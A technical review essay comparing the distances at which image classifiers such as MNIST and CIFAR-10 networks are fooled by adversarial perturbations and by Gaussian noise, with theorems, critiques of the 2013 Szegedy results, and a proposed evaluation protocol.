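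*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) tested the relationship in the opposite direction, using distances to predict errors in noise. For MNIST digits, it measured the distance along the gradient at which the label changed, then used these distances to estimate error rates for noise of size 0.1 and 0.3. The estimates fitted the measured rates well. The standard deviation of the distances was about half their mean, and a calculation that uses only the mean ignores this spread.

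### A bound for error sets of any shape

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let E be any error set, and let μ be the probability that noise of size σ moves a given image into it. The probability that a noisy copy of the image lies within a distance ε of E is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

Setting this expression to one half gives a limit on the median distance. If μ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within

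−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The limit is exact when E is a half-space.

In the original isoperimetric problem, the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter is a circle. In the Gaussian version, among all sets that noise has a given probability of hitting, a half-space is the one that noise is least likely to land near. A half-space is therefore the best case for the classifier, because any other arrangement of errors with the same error rate, including scattered pockets, puts the median noisy image at least as close to an error.

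The limit has the same form as the formula for D, but it applies to the distance from noisy images, not from the clean image at the centre of the noise. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise of size 0.1 has a length of about 5.54 that varies only slightly, so it exceeds 5.71 and causes an error about 1% of the time. The typical noisy image is about 0.17 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, nearly 25 times the distance that the half-space formula gives. An error rate in noise therefore implies an error near the clean image only if the error set has roughly the shape of a half-space.

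Ford and colleagues compared the inequality with measurements on the same five networks. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran projected gradient descent for 200 steps from each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the greatest distance the inequality allows, so they couldn't be much larger unless the classifier made fewer errors in noise. Because the search can overlook closer errors, the true medians may be somewhat below the limit.

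A similar theorem can cover clean data if its distribution is simple enough. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) used artificial data on high-dimensional spheres. It proved that, for a given error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the part of a sphere cut off by a flat plane. Three trained networks came close to this maximum at several stages of training. Such a proof requires an exact description of the data, which researchers don't have for photographs.

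### Noise around adversarial images

If an adversarial image sits in a small pocket of misclassified images, a little noise should move it out. Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested this in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* on three classifiers: a linear one for MNIST with about 7.5% test error, a convolutional network for MNIST with 0.8%, and OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They made 125 adversarial images for each classifier with a box-constrained L-BFGS search like the one from 2013, targeting random wrong labels. They then added noise to each adversarial image and to its original, with 100 samples at each noise level. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the adversarial pixel changes.

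Noise had to be much stronger than the original perturbation to completely rid the adversarial images of their wrong labels, especially for OverFeat. Noise as strong as the perturbation moves an image by about the distance between the original and the adversarial image, mostly at right angles to the perturbation. If the image often keeps its wrong label after such a move, the error region must be wide as well as close. But the original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Even a flat boundary would produce this difference, because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary, where a small change can bring the image back.

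The linear classifier is a useful control because the boundary between any two of its labels is exactly flat. Weak noise returned more of the linear classifier's adversarial images to the correct label than of the MNIST convolutional network's, but under the strongest noise more of the linear classifier's images stayed adversarial. The convolutional network's error regions therefore seem to be less extensive than half-spaces at long range, although they are far from being isolated points.

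Results for individual images varied widely around these averages. For OverFeat, usually either nearly all of the 100 samples around an image kept its label or nearly all lost it. Tabacof and Valle also drew noise from the actual values of the perturbation's pixel changes, which include more extreme values than a normal distribution. This noise changed more ImageNet labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance, but the two types had similar effects on MNIST. Tabacof and Valle concluded that many adversarial images, though not necessarily all, lie in regions where errors are fairly dense.

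### How many directions lead to a nearby error

Noise samples a region at random, whereas Paiton and colleagues mapped it deliberately with their 50 short perturbations at right angles to one another. Their optimiser kept every pixel within its valid range, while many earlier studies clipped pixels to that range afterwards, which changes the angles between perturbations.

The table gives the accuracy of their normally trained networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images and 500 MNIST digits when each image may move up to a certain distance along only one of these directions.

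| Dataset and length | 1st direction | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 70.5% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| MNIST, 2 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 15.1% | 32.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a distortion of length 0.25 is enough to fool the network on nearly every image along the first direction, and on most images along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to an image throughout a large, continuous subspace, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. They also reject the explanation that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples.

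Their result also conflicts with the simplest half-space model. For a flat boundary at distance D, let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances to it along directions at right angles to one another. The squared cosines of the angles between these directions and the shortest route can't add up to more than 1, so

D²/d₁² + D²/d₂² + … ≤ 1

If the first direction is the shortest route, its term in the sum equals 1, and no direction at right angles to it reaches the boundary. Fifty directions could have about the same length d only if D were at most d/7, so the search would have missed an error at least seven times closer. If each of the nine wrong labels has its own flat boundary, the limit rises from 1 to 9, but typical distances must still be at least 2.4 times the shortest. Since Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally further away throughout the subspace, curvature probably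 contributes as well.

They measured this curvature at boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 images, using ten directions per image. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, it tended to curve away on average. It was much flatter within random subspaces than within the subspaces of short adversarial perturbations. This may explain why the half-space model works fairly well for noise, which moves the image in random directions, even though it misses most of the directions an attacker could use.

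The MNIST results are closer to the simple model. A distortion of length 2 along the first direction fools the network on almost every digit, but the same length along the fifth direction fools it on few. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of digits, but all 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues suggest that the brightness limits made the search harder, because most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. These limits, rather than the shape of the boundary, may therefore explain part of the difference between the datasets.

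The search found one direction at a time, so the 50 directions may not be the best possible set. To explore the space between them, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations per subspace but counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, as few as 40% of the samples qualified. If the boundary were flat, half of all directions would lead away from it and be excluded. The curvature measurements required networks with smooth units, so they don't cover ReLU networks directly.

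### Theorems about how near an error must be

Measurements can show that particular networks have errors close to their images, but not that such errors are unavoidable. Several theorems address whether they are, under assumptions that real classifiers and photographs mostly don't satisfy.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) considers untrained networks with random weights and two labels. Rotating the input space of such a network has the same effect as drawing different random weights, so an original image is no more special than any rotated version of it. If the units are also odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, then each label goes to exactly half of the image's rotated versions, apart from ties. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that nearly all of these versions are close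 to one with the other label. The original image is therefore probably close to an image with the other label too.

For a fully connected network with d inputs, the theorem guarantees a different label within

τ‖x‖/√(d − 2)

of an image x, with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). For 784 inputs and a probability of 95%, τ is about 10.9, and the distance is 39% of the image's own L2 length. In the version for convolutional networks, d is only the number of values at each position in the image. A colour photograph has three and an MNIST digit has one, so the theorem gives no useful distance for ordinary images. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the change.

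Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a stronger result in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. For an image x with d input values, a single step along the gradient, of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, changes the label of a random convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. This distance is essentially the smallest possible, because even a random linear classifier typically requires a change of that order. By the √d argument for random directions, noise would need to be roughly as long as the image vector to have a similar effect.

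Their proof makes precise the idea that a network can be nearly linear over short distances. It first shows that three things are likely:

1. The network's score is between −a and a, where its sign determines the label.
2. The gradient of the score has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that distance. Following the gradient for a length of 2a/C changes the score by at least 4a/3, which reverses its sign. A slightly more technical argument shows the same for a single straight step.

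The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, smooth units (which excludes ReLU), layers that don't widen too much, and enough input channels. The distance of ‖x‖/√d also requires that most input values are not close to zero, which rules out the mostly black digits of MNIST. A more basic limitation is that the networks are random and untrained. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a nearby point gets a different label, but they don't show whether training moves such points closer or farther away.

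Other theorems cover any classifier, trained or not, but make assumptions about the images instead. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate one by Shafahi and colleagues for images in the cube of valid pixel values. Suppose that the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube's volume, and let U be the highest probability density of that class's images. An image from the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

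1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and 99.3% of them would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another label. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so the corresponding RMS distortion shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

This bound became uninformative when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little of the cube each class occupies. They fitted a box around each class's images. For photographs of seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average result implies that U is at least e^2458. The theorem then guarantees nothing for distances below about 28, which is half the diagonal of the cube. At 96 by 96 pixels, the threshold is about 160, close to the full diagonal of 166. The perturbations that fool real networks are far shorter, so the theorem can't explain them.

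Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem to targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label. If that label occupies a share V of the cube, reaching it adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 distance. For a share of one tenth, that is 0.86. This result also relies on U being small. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the gap in mean squared change narrowed as resolution increased on all three datasets.

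High dimension alone does not force errors to be close to correctly classified images. MNIST digits of different classes are at least 3.03 apart, so a classifier that labeled every point by its nearest digit in the dataset would make no errors within 1.5 of any of those digits, though this doesn't protect new ones. According to results that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to an exponentially small volume, and one does exist if the classes are also sufficiently far apart. Their measurements suggest that classes of photographs are confined in this way, but they consider checking the separation generally intractable for real images.

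## Where the comparison can mislead

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations of size 0.06 with Gaussian noise of size 1. The 0.06 is an average over images, each with its own distortion, while every image got noise of the same size. Differences like this can change the resulting factor of sixteen, in some cases by half. Most of the calculations below start from figures published in the 2013 paper, but none of them appear in it.

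### An average minimum is not a budget

Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall to 0% when an attacker may change each image by up to the average minimum distortion. Suppose the smallest RMS distortions that fool a classifier on three images are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. Their average is 0.06, but an attacker limited to 0.06 per image fools the classifier on only two of them. To fool it on all three, the limit would have to be 0.10.

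In Croce and Hein's robustness–perturbation curve for a later MNIST network, a distortion budget equal to the average minimum left 46.2% of the digits correctly labelled, and accuracy came close to zero only at twice that budget. If the minimum distortions for the 2013 networks had the same relative spread, a budget of 0.06 would have fooled those networks on a little over half of the digits instead of all of them. That is still about twenty times the error rate under noise of the same size, which was at most 2.6%.

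Noise of size 1 caused errors on only about half of the digits, and a distortion budget close to the average minimum would have done the same. The factor of sixteen is therefore roughly the ratio of noise to distortion at an error rate of about 50%, provided that the unidentified classifier behaved like the others. The ratio falls to about eight with a budget of about 0.12, but that budget would have fooled the 2013 networks on nearly every digit, so the error rates no longer match.

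Two classifiers with the same average can also behave differently, and which one looks more robust depends on the budget. A classifier with minimum distortions of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 has the same average as the one in the first example. With a budget of 0.04, an attacker can fool the earlier classifier on one image and this one on none. With a budget of 0.08, an attacker can fool the earlier classifier on two images and this one on all three.

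Scionis and colleagues found many such reversals among their 30 classifiers. When they moved away from the standard L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers changed rank by at least five places. With L∞ distance, all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two. To avoid choosing a budget, they propose ranking classifiers by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical classifier that matches the best of the group on every image. The area under a curve equals the average minimum distortion, so ranking by the average gives the same order. The average is therefore a reasonable summary of the whole curve, but it should not be read as a budget.

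The average distortion also depends on how researchers treat images that the classifier already mislabels. These images need no change, so researchers can count their minimum distortion as 0 or leave them out. Szegedy and colleagues don't say which they did. The choice makes no difference for their first two sigmoid networks, which labelled every training digit correctly. But the linear classifier with λ = 1 mislabelled 21.2% of the training digits. If those digits count as 0 in its average of 0.14, the average for the rest is 0.14/0.788, or about 0.18.

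### Clipping the noise

The 2013 search kept every pixel of an adversarial image between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues don't say whether they also clipped the noisy images to this range. Clipping makes a big difference for noise of size 1 on mostly black digits.

Take a black pixel, with a value of 0, and add a draw g from the standard normal distribution. Half of the draws are negative, and after clipping they leave the pixel black. About 34% are between 0 and 1 and brighten the pixel by g. The remaining 16% are above 1 and turn it white. With φ for the normal density, the average change is

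φ(0) − φ(1) + P(g > 1) = 0.399 − 0.242 + 0.159 ≈ 0.32

and the mean squared change is

P(0 < g < 1) − φ(1) + P(g > 1) = 0.341 − 0.242 + 0.159 ≈ 0.258

Clipping reduces noise of "size 1" to about half that size, whatever the image. A black pixel gets lighter, with an RMS change of about 0.51. A white pixel has the same RMS change but gets darker, and a mid-grey pixel has an RMS change of 0.43 with no average shift. The clipped noise is therefore about eight times as large as a perturbation of 0.063. Without clipping, it would be about sixteen times as large.

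| Noise setting σ | RMS change of a black pixel after clipping | Average brightening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.042 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The 2013 tables list average distortions of 0.1 and 0.3 for Gaussian noise with those standard deviations. On mostly black digits, clipping the noise would have reduced the distortions to about 0.07 and 0.21. Either Szegedy and colleagues didn't clip the noise, or they listed its standard deviation without measuring the resulting distortion.

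Clipping shortens the change, which should reduce errors, but it also brightens the background on average, which could increase them. On an all-black image, this brightening alone would have an L2 length of 0.32 × 28, or about 9, roughly five times the length of the adversarial perturbations. In a linear classifier, its effect depends on whether the positive and negative weights on the background cancel. If the 51% accuracy was measured with clipped noise, finding the accuracy without clipping would take a new measurement.

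Researchers can instead adjust the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping. Simply enlarging it pushes more pixels to their limits, which increases the clipping, so earlier software found the right factor by repeated guessing. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact method. Let δᵢ be the noise in pixel i, η the factor that multiplies all the noise, and sᵢ the distance from the pixel's original value to the limit it is moving towards. The squared L2 length after clipping is

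Σ min(η²δᵢ², sᵢ²)

This sum increases piecewise linearly with η², and its slope changes whenever another pixel reaches its limit. Sorting the values of η² where the slope changes lets us find the linear segment that contains the desired length, and a single division then gives η².

For example, if an image has pixel values (0.2, 0.9) and the noise is (0.3, 0.4), the intended change has length 0.5. The second pixel can only rise by 0.1, so clipping shortens the change to √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.32. Scaling the noise by η before clipping restores the intended length when 0.09η² + 0.01 = 0.25, which gives η ≈ 1.63. The first pixel then rises by 0.49 and the second by 0.1.

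Gaussian noise clipped to the allowed brightness range cannot reach an RMS size of 1 on an MNIST digit, however much it is scaled up. About half of the black pixels get negative noise and stay black. Even if all the others turn white, the RMS change is only √0.5, or about 0.71. Gaussian noise can reach a size of 1 only by leaving the brightness range, which the adversarial search was not allowed to do.

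### Units and a misprinted formula

When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations to a size of 0.1 for the tests on other networks, they gave the formula as

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

Here x is the original image and x′ is the adversarial one. Dividing x′ − x by its L2 length and multiplying by 0.1 gives a change with an L2 length of 0.1. On MNIST, that is an RMS distortion of 0.1/28, or 0.0036. The tables list an RMS distortion of 0.1, which requires a multiplier of 2.8.

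The error rates suggest that the formula is a misprint and the tables are right. The printed formula would have shrunk the perturbations to about a seventeenth of their original size, so they should have fooled the other networks less often, but the error rates rose, in one case from 26.2% to 98%.

The paper also describes the step from 0.06 to 0.1 as an average increase of 40%, but it is an increase of 67%. The 40% was probably calculated as a share of 0.1 instead of 0.06. Readers who rely on the 40% figure will therefore think that error rates rose more steeply with distortion size than they did.

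For one set of images, the ratio of noise to adversarial distortion is the same whether we use RMS distortion or L2 length, because the factor of √n cancels. The choice matters when images have different resolutions. For example, replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit and its perturbation with a two-by-two block of identical pixels leaves their appearance and the RMS distortion of 0.06 unchanged, but doubles the L2 length from 1.68 to 3.36.

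RMS distortion and L2 length can rank perturbations in opposite orders, as they do for AlexNet and the sigmoid networks. RMS distortion is a better guide to how faint an evenly spread change looks. L2 length is the one to compare with σ when predicting errors in noise, because the half-space formula Φ(−D/σ) uses the full distance D to the boundary.

The effect of noise with a given σ also depends on resolution. If someone adds independent noise with the same σ to every pixel of the enlarged digit, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise and leaves the digit intact. A person or classifier that pools neighbouring pixels therefore has an easier task on the larger image.

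### Small and mismatched samples

Two of the linear classifiers seem to have done better on noisy digits than on clean ones, probably because the two sets of error rates come from different samples of digits. With λ = 0.0001, the error rate was 6.7% on clean training digits and 5.0% with noise of size 0.1. With λ = 1, it was 21.2% on clean digits and 18.3% with the noise. Noise can occasionally correct a mistake, but it usually causes more than it corrects.

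Szegedy and colleagues probably used about 256 digits when they tested the six original classifiers on each other's adversarial images. Nearly every error rate in that test is a multiple of 1/256, after rounding. For example, 11.7% is 30/256, 15.6% is 40/256 and 22.7% is 58/256. Rates measured on all 60,000 training digits would fit this pattern much less often.

In a sample of 256, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a true error rate of 6.7% and 2.6 points for a rate of 21.2%. The two classifiers' apparent improvements of 1.7 and 2.9 points are only slightly larger than one standard error, so they can easily be due to chance.

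Other figures from this test are equally uncertain. The two sigmoid networks made no errors on 256 digits with noise of size 0.1, but the true error rate could still be up to about 1.2%. With noise of size 0.3, they misclassified 13 and 11 digits (5% and 4.3%). The true rate for the first network could be anywhere from about 3% to 8.5%, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

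In the later test on networks A, B and C, the error rates for perturbations at their original size also fit the pattern. For example, 6.25% is exactly 16/256. Most of the rates for noise don't fit it, so the noise results may come from a larger sample, perhaps the whole test set. If so, the two rates were measured on different sets of digits, though this doesn't bias the comparison if both samples were random.

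The 51% accuracy was measured on a "randomly chosen subset of MNIST" whose size the paper doesn't give. If that sample also had 256 digits, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 57%. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 2.6% and 100%, but they matter when someone uses the figures to test a theory that makes exact predictions.

### One error rate for a whole dataset

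The formula D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) applies to a single image, where μ is the error rate on noisy copies of that image. Using the error rate for a whole dataset instead can give a badly wrong result, even if the half-space model is exactly right for every image.

For the 2013 network with two layers of 100 units, the 5% error rate in noise of size 0.3 gives a distance of 0.49, while the adversarial perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.62. Someone might conclude that the search overstated the distances threefold.

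In a hypothetical set of 100 digits, 90 are 1.8 away from a flat boundary and 10 are almost on it. Noise of size 0.3 almost never changes the labels of the 90, but it changes those of the other 10 about half the time. The error rate for the whole set is 5%, and the average distance is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. Both figures match those of the 2013 network without an error in any distance, but no digit is at the calculated distance of 0.49.

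Real digits aren't divided this neatly, and the spread of their distances probably explains only part of the discrepancy. Under the half-space model, the distance inferred from the error rate of a set of correctly labelled images equals their true average distance only if all the distances are equal. Otherwise it is always smaller, because images close to the boundary add more errors than distant ones remove.

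Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring both quantities for each image. Nobody can repeat their analysis with the results in the 2013 paper, because it gives only averages.

### Whether people can still read the digits

Counting an answer as an error assumes that the picture still has its original label. Ford and colleagues state this assumption and note that it is common in research on noise. It is safe for most changes of size 0.06. For noise of size 1, Szegedy and colleagues described the digits as "hardly readable" but didn't test how accurately people could read them. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge whether the classifier's 51% accuracy is good or poor.

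Noise of size 1 clearly leaves enough information in the image to identify the digit. The two closest MNIST digits of different classes are 3.03 apart. If unclipped noise of size 1 is added to one of them, an observer who knows exactly what both look like will choose the wrong one with probability Φ(−3.03/2), or about 6.5%. Other pairs are further apart and easier to distinguish. Real classifiers have a harder task than this observer, because they must recognise handwriting they haven't seen before.

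*A Novel Handwritten Digit Classification System Based on Convolutional Neural Network Approach* supports this at half that noise level. It reports 99.40% accuracy for a network trained and tested on MNIST digits with noise of size 0.5, although it describes the digits as extremely hard to classify even for the human eye. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) calls black-and-white versions of the digits "barely identifiable by a human observer" at size 1. Both descriptions, like the one from 2013, are impressions.

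Readability is a poor test of whether a noisy image still contains enough information to identify its label, because people can find an image unreadable long before that information is gone. According to *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*, Pelli and colleagues found that people identifying 26 letters in broadband noise were only about 10% as efficient as an ideal observer. Broadband noise, like Gaussian pixel noise, contains both fine and coarse detail. At 10% efficiency, people need ten times the signal energy, or about three times the contrast, to match the ideal observer's accuracy.

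The closest thing to a human baseline on MNIST comes from Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. They showed 60 people noisy images of the digits 1 to 8 for 300 milliseconds each and asked which digit they had seen. Each person saw all 480 images twice. The noise was uniform, ranging from 0 to 0.5 for easy images and 0 to 0.8 for difficult ones, which gives standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.23.

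On average, people gave different answers on the two showings for 36% of the images. At least one of two different answers must be wrong, so the average error rate was at least 18%. The 2013 sigmoid networks made only about 5% errors in stronger Gaussian noise, of size 0.3. Rafiei and colleagues had also enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 84 by 84 before adding the noise, which should have made them easier to read. But their participants saw the digits only briefly and were told in half of the trials to put speed before accuracy, so the result doesn't show how well people read noisy digits when they can take their time.

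In *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025) describe how the researchers matched a network, RTNet, to these participants. RTNet has randomly varying weights and processes each image repeatedly until it has enough evidence for one digit. To bring its accuracy down to the human level, the researchers had to set the noise in its images to 2.1 for the easy condition and 4.1 for the difficult one. The images people saw had average noise values of 0.25 and 0.4. If both sets of values use the same scale, the network tolerated eight to ten times as much noise, but Shekhar and colleagues don't say whether they do.

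People have usually recognized objects in degraded photographs better than networks that had no training on noise. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reported this for Gaussian noise and blur. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, measured the difference with 20 people, eight standard networks and 800 photographs from 16 categories. They rated each noisy image by its signal share, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. In Gaussian noise, people were right half the time at a signal share of 0.255, while the networks needed 0.535. That is 2.9 units of noise per unit of signal for people and 0.87 for the networks, so people tolerated more than three times as much noise relative to the signal.

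Much of this advantage came from the networks' training. Jang and colleagues trained one of them, VGG-19, on a mixture of clean and noisy images from the same 16 categories. It then recognised new photographs in noise better than any of the 20 people did.

Human performance also depends on what the picture shows. *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* reports that people needed a signal share of 0.17 for faces and 0.26 for objects. Practice may matter too, so *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* measured people's thresholds before and after four training sessions. Results for faces or objects therefore can't be assumed to apply to digits. None of these experiments measured how accurately people read MNIST digits in Gaussian noise of size 1, so it is unclear whether 51% is better or worse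 than human performance.

### A fairer test

A new comparison could avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Choose at least 1,000 test images at random and use the same ones for both distortions. Report the error rate on the clean images, and leave the images the classifier already mislabels out of the distance calculations.
2. Keep all changed images within the brightness range, and rescale the noise with the method of Rauber and Bethge so that its size is correct after clipping. Give every size both as RMS distortion and as L2 length. Test unclipped noise separately, if at all.
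3. Search for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each image with several strong minimum-norm attacks and random restarts, and keep the shortest result. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues are suitable for this.
4. Test each image with at least 1,000 noise samples at each of several sizes. An error rate of 1% then has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With only 100 samples, the standard error would be as large as the rate itself.
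5. Plot accuracy against size for both distortions on the same axes, and compare the sizes at which they cause the same error rate, such as 1%, 10% or 50%.
6. For each image, divide the noise size that causes a chosen error rate by the minimum distortion. Report the median of these ratios and the range that contains the middle half of them.
7. Show the noisy images to people without a time limit, with the same choice of labels as the classifier, and record how much practice they have had.

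Step 6 uses the median because a few images very close to the boundary can dominate an average of ratios. If noise of size 0.4 causes the chosen error rate on each of three images whose minimum distortions are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, the ratios are 20, 6.7 and 4. Their median is 6.7, but the first image raises their average to 10.2.

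## How far the gap holds for later networks and datasets

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio repeated the 2013 paper's distortion measurement on MNIST in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the sigmoids in the fully connected networks with ReLUs and added a convolutional network, which the original experiments lacked.

| MNIST network | Test error | Average RMS distortion | L2 length |
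|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.77% | 0.084 | 2.35 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.65% | 0.087 | 2.44 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 2.0% | 0.098 | 2.74 |
| Convolutional | 0.90% | 0.095 | 2.66 |

The convolutional network made about half as many test errors as the networks with layers of 100 and 200 units, but it took only 9% to 13% more distortion to fool.

The networks with layers of 100 and 200 units needed 34% to 45% more distortion than their 2013 counterparts. The change of unit may be responsible, because Bell and colleagues later measured 0.086 and 0.087 for ReLU networks of the same sizes. The search was also coarser than in 2013. Gu and Rigazio didn't look for the best penalty constant c for each digit, but chose one value per network that fooled it on at least 99% of digits. A constant that is small enough for the hardest digits pushes the easy ones further past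 the boundary than necessary, so these averages probably overstate the minimum distortions. (The paper's formula for distortion also lacks a square root. Taken literally, it would turn 0.084 into an RMS distortion of 0.29, far above other results for such networks, so this is probably a misprint.)

Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder to turn the adversarial digits back into the originals, and placed it in front of each classifier. Error rates on the old adversarial images fell from nearly 100% to between 2% and 10%. But a new search against the autoencoder and classifier together found adversarial images with an average distortion of only 0.038 to 0.051, or 1.1 to 1.4 in L2 length. This is about half the distortion needed to fool the classifiers alone, so adding the autoencoder made the system easier to fool.

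### Thresholding on MNIST

Adversarial training was more successful. Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on perturbations that could change every pixel by up to 0.3. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites an accuracy of 88.79% for this network under attacks of that size. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford and colleagues) compares the same network with an ordinary one on random changes.

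| Random change to the digits | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, size 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise, only along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random warping | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an L2 length of about 8.4 before clipping. With this noise added, the adversarially trained network made seven times as many errors as the ordinary one. The ordinary network's error rate was 3.1%, slightly below the 5% and 4.3% of the 2013 sigmoid networks.

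The likely cause is that most MNIST pixels are almost completely black or white, so a network can learn to treat everything below a threshold as black and everything above it as white. With a threshold of 0.5, changing black or white pixels by less than 0.5 has no effect, however many pixels change. Ford and colleagues cite earlier work finding that Madry's network seems to apply such a threshold.

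Gaussian noise crosses the threshold because its draws have no upper limit. At σ = 0.3, about 4.8% of draws are large enough to push a black pixel above 0.5 or a white one below it. Thresholding then flips these pixels, about 37 per digit, fully from black to white or white to black. An ordinary network adds up all the changes, large and small, and they mostly cancel.

An attacker limited by L2 length can get past the threshold too. Moving a black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so flipping eight of them takes a total L2 length of only √(8 × 0.25) ≈ 1.41. Grey pixels at the edge of a stroke need smaller changes.

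Schott and colleagues tested thresholding on its own by training a convolutional network on digits rounded to black and white. For each test digit, they recorded the smallest change that any of their attacks found, then compared the median with that of an ordinary convolutional network. Rounding raised the median L∞ distance from 0.08 to 0.34, the same as for Madry's network, but lowered the median L2 distance from 1.1 to 0.9. Madry's network was the easiest of the six classifiers they tested to fool by changing only a few pixels. Four pixels were enough for half of the digits, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

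A defence that works on MNIST may depend on its pixels being mostly black or white. Photographs contain many intermediate brightness values, and rounding them to black or white would remove much of the picture along with the perturbation.

The result for noise along the 100 main directions is harder to explain. As Ford and colleagues describe it, this noise is ordinary Gaussian noise with everything outside those directions removed, which reduces its typical length from 8.4 to 3. Removing part of the noise could not raise the error rate if the decision boundary were flat, but the ordinary network's error rate rose from 3.1% to 36.7%. Either the boundary is far from flat at this distance, or Ford and colleagues enlarged the remaining noise.

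### Both distances on the same MNIST classifiers

Schott and colleagues also used Gaussian noise as an attack, so their results give both distances for each classifier. This attack succeeds as soon as one noisy image gets the wrong label. The table therefore lists the lengths at which noise can fool the classifier, and noise would have to be longer to fool it half the time. All figures are medians, and digits that a classifier already mislabelled count as 0.

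| MNIST classifier | Minimum distortion, L2 (RMS) | Successful noise, L2 (RMS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 1.1 (0.039) | 5.2 (0.19) | 4.7 |
| Convolutional, rounded pixels | 0.9 (0.032) | 3.4 (0.12) | 3.8 |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 1.4 (0.050) | 5.4 (0.19) | 3.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 (0.054) | Failed on most digits | – |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 1.3 (0.046) | 5.6 (0.20) | 4.3 |
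| Analysis by synthesis | 2.3 (0.082) | 10.9 (0.39) | 4.7 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar stored digit. Noise rarely fools it, because a random change moves the image away from all the stored digits by nearly the same amount. Analysis by synthesis, Schott and colleagues' own design, trains a separate model to generate digits of each class, then chooses the class whose model can best reproduce the image.

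Across the five classifiers with figures for both minimum distortion and random noise, the minimum distortion varies by a factor of 2.6, but the ratio of noise to minimum distortion varies only from 3.8 to 4.7. Bell and colleagues also found a stable ratio. Theirs was higher, about 7 to 8, because they measured the noise that changes 30% of labels. At least on MNIST, a classifier that takes a larger perturbation to fool usually also withstands more noise.

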